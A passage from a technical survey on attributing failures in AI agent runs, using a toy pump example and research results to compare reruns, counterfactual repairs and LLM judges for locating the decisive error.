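| Seal | What happened | Opposite choice, world A | Opposite choice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Clamp, held | No clamp, bursts | No clamp, holds |
| Sound | No clamp, held | Clamp, holds | Clamp, bursts |

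If a pump that holds counts as 1 and a burst as 0, the average effect of a clamp is

World A: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = +½

World B: ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 1) = −½

No log contains the two columns on the right. A judge might still guess correctly, but only from prior knowledge of clamps. Zhang therefore classes a judge's verdict as a prediction, the weakest of four kinds of evidence, unless someone has checked such verdicts against reruns.

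Reruns are the strongest kind. Zhang's other result concerns the quantity

Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′)]

where R(a) is the return after the original action and R(a′) the return after an alternative. If we restore the exact state before the step, run both actions and let both runs continue under the same rules, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of Δ. Both actions must be possible in that state. As with φ-PPO's replays, the result depends on the alternative: for the cheap seal, Δ is −40 against a sound seal and −20 against a coin toss between the two.

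Restoring the exact state is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state five times and continued with fixed actions. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved states omitted the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

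### A correction that works nine times in ten

The definition of a decisive error assumes that a correction either always prevents the failure or never does. Suppose a pump with a cheap seal bursts. Reruns with a sound seal avoid the burst nine times in ten, but reruns with the cheap seal also avoid it five times in ten, because chance events differ between reruns. If an investigator changed only an irrelevant valve choice and reran the pump once, that change would have an even chance of seeming to prevent the burst.

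Looking for the earliest step makes this worse. Suppose the program chose the seal at step 60 and the 59 choices before it were irrelevant. An investigator corrects step 1, then step 2, and so on, rerunning the program once for each, and stops at the first rerun without a burst. Each rerun chooses the seal again by a coin toss, so it avoids the burst 70% of the time. In 97% of cases, the investigator would blame one of the first three steps.

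Inserting errors into successful runs can mislabel the decisive error in the same way. Suppose somebody adds a harmless log entry to a successful run in which the pump has a cheap seal, then continues the run from there with new random outcomes. The seal will make the pump burst half the time. Keeping only the failures would then label the log entry as the decisive error.

The solution is to measure how much a replacement action changes the probability of success, using reruns with the original action as the baseline. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and update stock. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the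 success rate with the original action. For the pump, replacing the cheap seal would score 90 − 50 = 40 points on average, and replacing any later choice would score 0.

They tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reruns from a random step with nothing changed succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without the subtraction a useless diagnosis would have received considerable credit.

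The models did well partly because Canale and Soulis chose recurring failures, keeping only those where at most one of five unchanged reruns succeeded. A burst with a cheap seal would pass that test only 19% of the time. The benchmark therefore measures how well models repair systematic mistakes and provides little evidence about harms that depend on chance.

### Where the chance of success falls

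In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reruns to test judges on software repair. They estimated the agent's chance of success at many points in each of 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 reruns per failed run. They called the step where that chance dropped most the decisive step. Four judges, all OpenAI models, marked the first mistake in the same failed runs.

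Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels fell on the measured drop. Of the 95 different labelled steps that the team tested directly, 64 showed no drop. A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labels tested.

These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy. In simulations, even the full set of reruns identified the exact step only 28% of the time, so a perfect judge would often have disagreed with the measurement. The direct tests used as few as 16 reruns on each side of a step, which gives a standard error of up to 0.18, so some small drops will have gone undetected.

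The results for restarts are more convincing. Shen and colleagues calculated that the agent's success rate would rise from 44% to 57% if it were restarted once a fresh start had become clearly better than continuing. Restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest judges also found "mistakes" in 8 of 10 successful runs. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

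Judges differ in how early a step they choose. The two GPT-6 judges typically chose a step 23% of the way through the run, while GPT-5.5 chose one at 39% and the older o3 at 47%. The largest drop typically came at 28%, often when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis while still reading files. In *ReplayRCA*, where models had to propose a repair, the chosen step was 80% of the way through on average. The position therefore depends on the question as well as the judge. It also depends on the logs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early.

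For the pump, blaming the step with the largest drop in the chance of success would be as misleading as blaming the one with the largest penalty in RUDDER's redistribution. The cheap seal lowers the chance of avoiding a burst by 0.2 and bad luck at step 100 lowers it by 0.5, so the burst itself would count as the decisive step. Shen and colleagues equate the drop with the advantage only for deterministic environments, a condition that software tests nearly meet but pumps and patients don't.

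### Several causes and missed chances

A run can also fail without any single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 software failures, every step accounted for less than half of the total loss. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the logs in another collection of 143 contained more than one marked error, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly allows several steps to count as causes of the same failure.

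The standard definition handles joint causes badly. If either of two faults would have burst the pump on its own, neither is blamed, because correcting only one would not have prevented the burst. If the burst needed both faults, correcting either would have prevented it, and the earlier one is blamed only because it came first. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by using Shapley values to divide the blame. In a synthetic test, two interacting steps received almost equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

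Missed chances to recover raise a similar problem. Suppose the program fits a cheap seal and then, at step 50, skips a clamp that would have halved the risk.

| Correction | Probability of a burst | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – |
| Add the clamp | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fit a sound seal | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.65, which is more than the two corrections achieve together, because a clamp matters less when the seal is sound. Blaming the seal for 0.40 and the missing clamp for 0.25 would therefore count some of the blame twice.

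In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues blame only the step that introduced an error, provided no later step repaired it. In one of their logs, an agent planning a trip mistakes a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. Later checks correct a different error in the budget but miss this one. The agent that misread the price gets all the blame. This rule is reasonable for finding where an error began, but a developer who wants to prevent such failures might find it easier to improve the checks.

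Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failures of a customer-service agent for the step after which success was no longer possible. After every action that changed the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 failures (11.1%) had a step that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded.

For those failures, the label is placed by convention at the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a verified step, the same rule did little better than chance. With the same agent, the share of failures with a verified step ranged from 2% for shop customers to 36% for airline customers, so how often a benchmark's question has a definite answer depends largely on its choice of tasks.

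Even when reruns confirm that a repair works, a repair at another step may work too. In one *ReplayRCA* failure with 44 steps, nine models proposed replacing the agent's email to the customer at step 43. Four or five of the five reruns then succeeded, compared with one with the original email. Two other models proposed looking up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from none to three. Canale and Soulis credit both repairs and note that an effective repair need not be at the step where the failure began.
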